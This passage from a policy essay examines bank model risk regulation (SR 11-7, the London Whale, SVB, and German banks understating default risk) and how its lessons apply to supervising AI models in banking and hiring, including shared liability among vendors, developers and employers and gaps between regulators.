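Nobody seems to have measured how many losses SR 11-7 prevented. The Federal Reserve and the OCC introduced it together, so researchers had few similar banks outside its coverage to use as a comparison. The FDIC didn't adopt it until 2017, but it mostly supervises smaller banks.

Two well-known failures show that guidance can do little when a bank resists it. According to an order by the OCC (2013), a JPMorgan Chase trading office breached its risk limits in early 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, and the bank introduced a new model for measuring that risk during the same period. The OCC put the resulting loss at more than $6 billion and listed inadequate model development and implementation among the bank's deficiencies.

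Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had formally warned it that its interest-rate model was inaccurate, as BusinessLIVE's *SBV risk model not at aligned with reality* (2023) reports from a Senate hearing. The Federal Reserve's own review found that management had switched to less conservative stress-test assumptions, which masked some of the risk. In Senate testimony, Kupiec (2023) complained that virtually all the supervisors' recommendations concerned the bank's procedures for measuring risk and setting limits, and that none dealt with its precarious funding. Identifying the faulty model was not enough, because the bank could change it and nobody made the bank do so in time.

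The best measurements come from Germany and concern a different rule. From 2007, large German banks could use their own models to estimate a borrower's chance of default, once a supervisor had approved them. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so a company might have loans from two banks at a time when the estimates affected capital for only one of the loans.

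In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found that banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates affected how much capital the banks had to hold. If the banks had used actual default rates, the required capital for all loans under the new model-based approach would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks charged at least as much interest on the loans with lower estimates, so they probably knew about the risk.

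The error was larger for loans the banks made in the year after the reform than for loans from the year before, which suggests that they did not simply lower their estimates for existing borrowers once a model was in force. An examiner who had approved a sensible design could easily have missed this. Behn and colleagues found it by comparing predictions with defaults, which is the third of the checks in SR 11-7. That American guidance does not itself reward a low estimate, so the finding isn't evidence that SR 11-7 failed. It is a reason not to let AI vendors escape duties by reporting a small enough bias, and to have an inspector run that test herself.

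### The part that banks must now work out themselves

Companies had begun to extend this approach to language models. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) expanded the design review to cover prompts and adapted the tests of results to catch answers that are correct but unacceptably worded. According to *Responsible Innovation* (2025), the main obstacle is that banks can see very little of the training data or workings of a model they rent.

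In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to 15 years of experience, comments from industry and advances in modelling. The new guidance keeps the three checks but is less strict. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, drops the annual review, and no longer mentions overrides. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

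The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers the loan formula, but not an agent that reads a borrower's documents and recommends a decision. The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the new text and noted that examiners had often evaluated banks' AI under this framework (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). American Banker's *Regulators’ guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many AI concerns themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on the subject.

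The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for examiners, which refers to AI as "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. Under its sensible, use-based test, a bank's controls could depend more on what happens if the system fails than on how technically sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can move money may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may reassess each use after a material change, and may adapt its checks for models that a vendor updates continuously. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and nearly all of it describes what a bank "may" do.

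The regulators with the most experience of combining the two approaches have made the combination optional for the systems where it is hardest. A bank can't compare an agent's free-form answers with results as easily as it compares predicted defaults with real ones, and it can't review a design that the developer keeps secret. These practical difficulties are at least as good a reason to require developers to disclose information as they are to exempt banks.

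### Paying twice, passing the blame and leaving gaps

Critics can fairly object that a combined system would have several companies test the same thing. In the earlier invented example, 100 vendors served 60,000 employers, or 600 each. If every employer repeated its vendor's bias test after every update, each vendor's 600 customers would all do the same work. It would be better for each company to test what it adds, so the vendor would test the score and the employer would test its reviewers. The employer would still need a small check on its own applicants, who may differ from those in the vendor's test.

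Even then, fixed costs favour large companies. Behn and colleagues found that only the largest German banks adopted the model-based approach, because compliance was so expensive. These banks then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. More AI developers will face both sets of rules if the thresholds stay where they are. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

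Shared duties also make it easier for each company to blame another. The employer can point to the vendor's score, the vendor to the developer's update, and the developer to the vendor's instructions. A rejected applicant shouldn't have to work out who is at fault. She could bring her complaint to the employer, which could then recover its costs from the vendor or developer in proportion to their share of the fault.

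An investigator can often find out whose fault it was by running the rejected application through the old and new versions of the model, with the vendor's instructions unchanged. She needs to run each version several times because the answers vary. If the score averages 74 with the old version and 66 with the new one, the update lowered the score. But she can do this only if the developer has kept the old version. Colorado's three-year record of version numbers will be much less useful if developers delete the models themselves before the three years are up.

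Gaps between regulators are harder to fix. Several agencies supervised JPMorgan, and the OCC was responsible for the subsidiaries whose surplus deposits the trading office invested (Zeissler and Metrick 2014, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E*). This division of work was fairly clear but did not prevent the loss. Supervision of banks' AI is now becoming divided too. In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own examination questions and risk tiers, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. That same month, four federal agencies asked for comments on proposed guidance about banks' vendors (Federal Reserve 2026, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*).

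In hiring, the agencies have even less reason to talk to each other. Suppose an update to a language model makes a popular screening tool reject more parents, and three people complain in each of 20 states. Each state's officials see three unrelated complaints and may assume that the federal government has tested the model. A federal frontier regulator is not told, because unfair rejections are not a catastrophic risk and developers don't have to report them. If the agencies kept a shared register of complaints by model version, they would see that all 60 complaints followed the same update.
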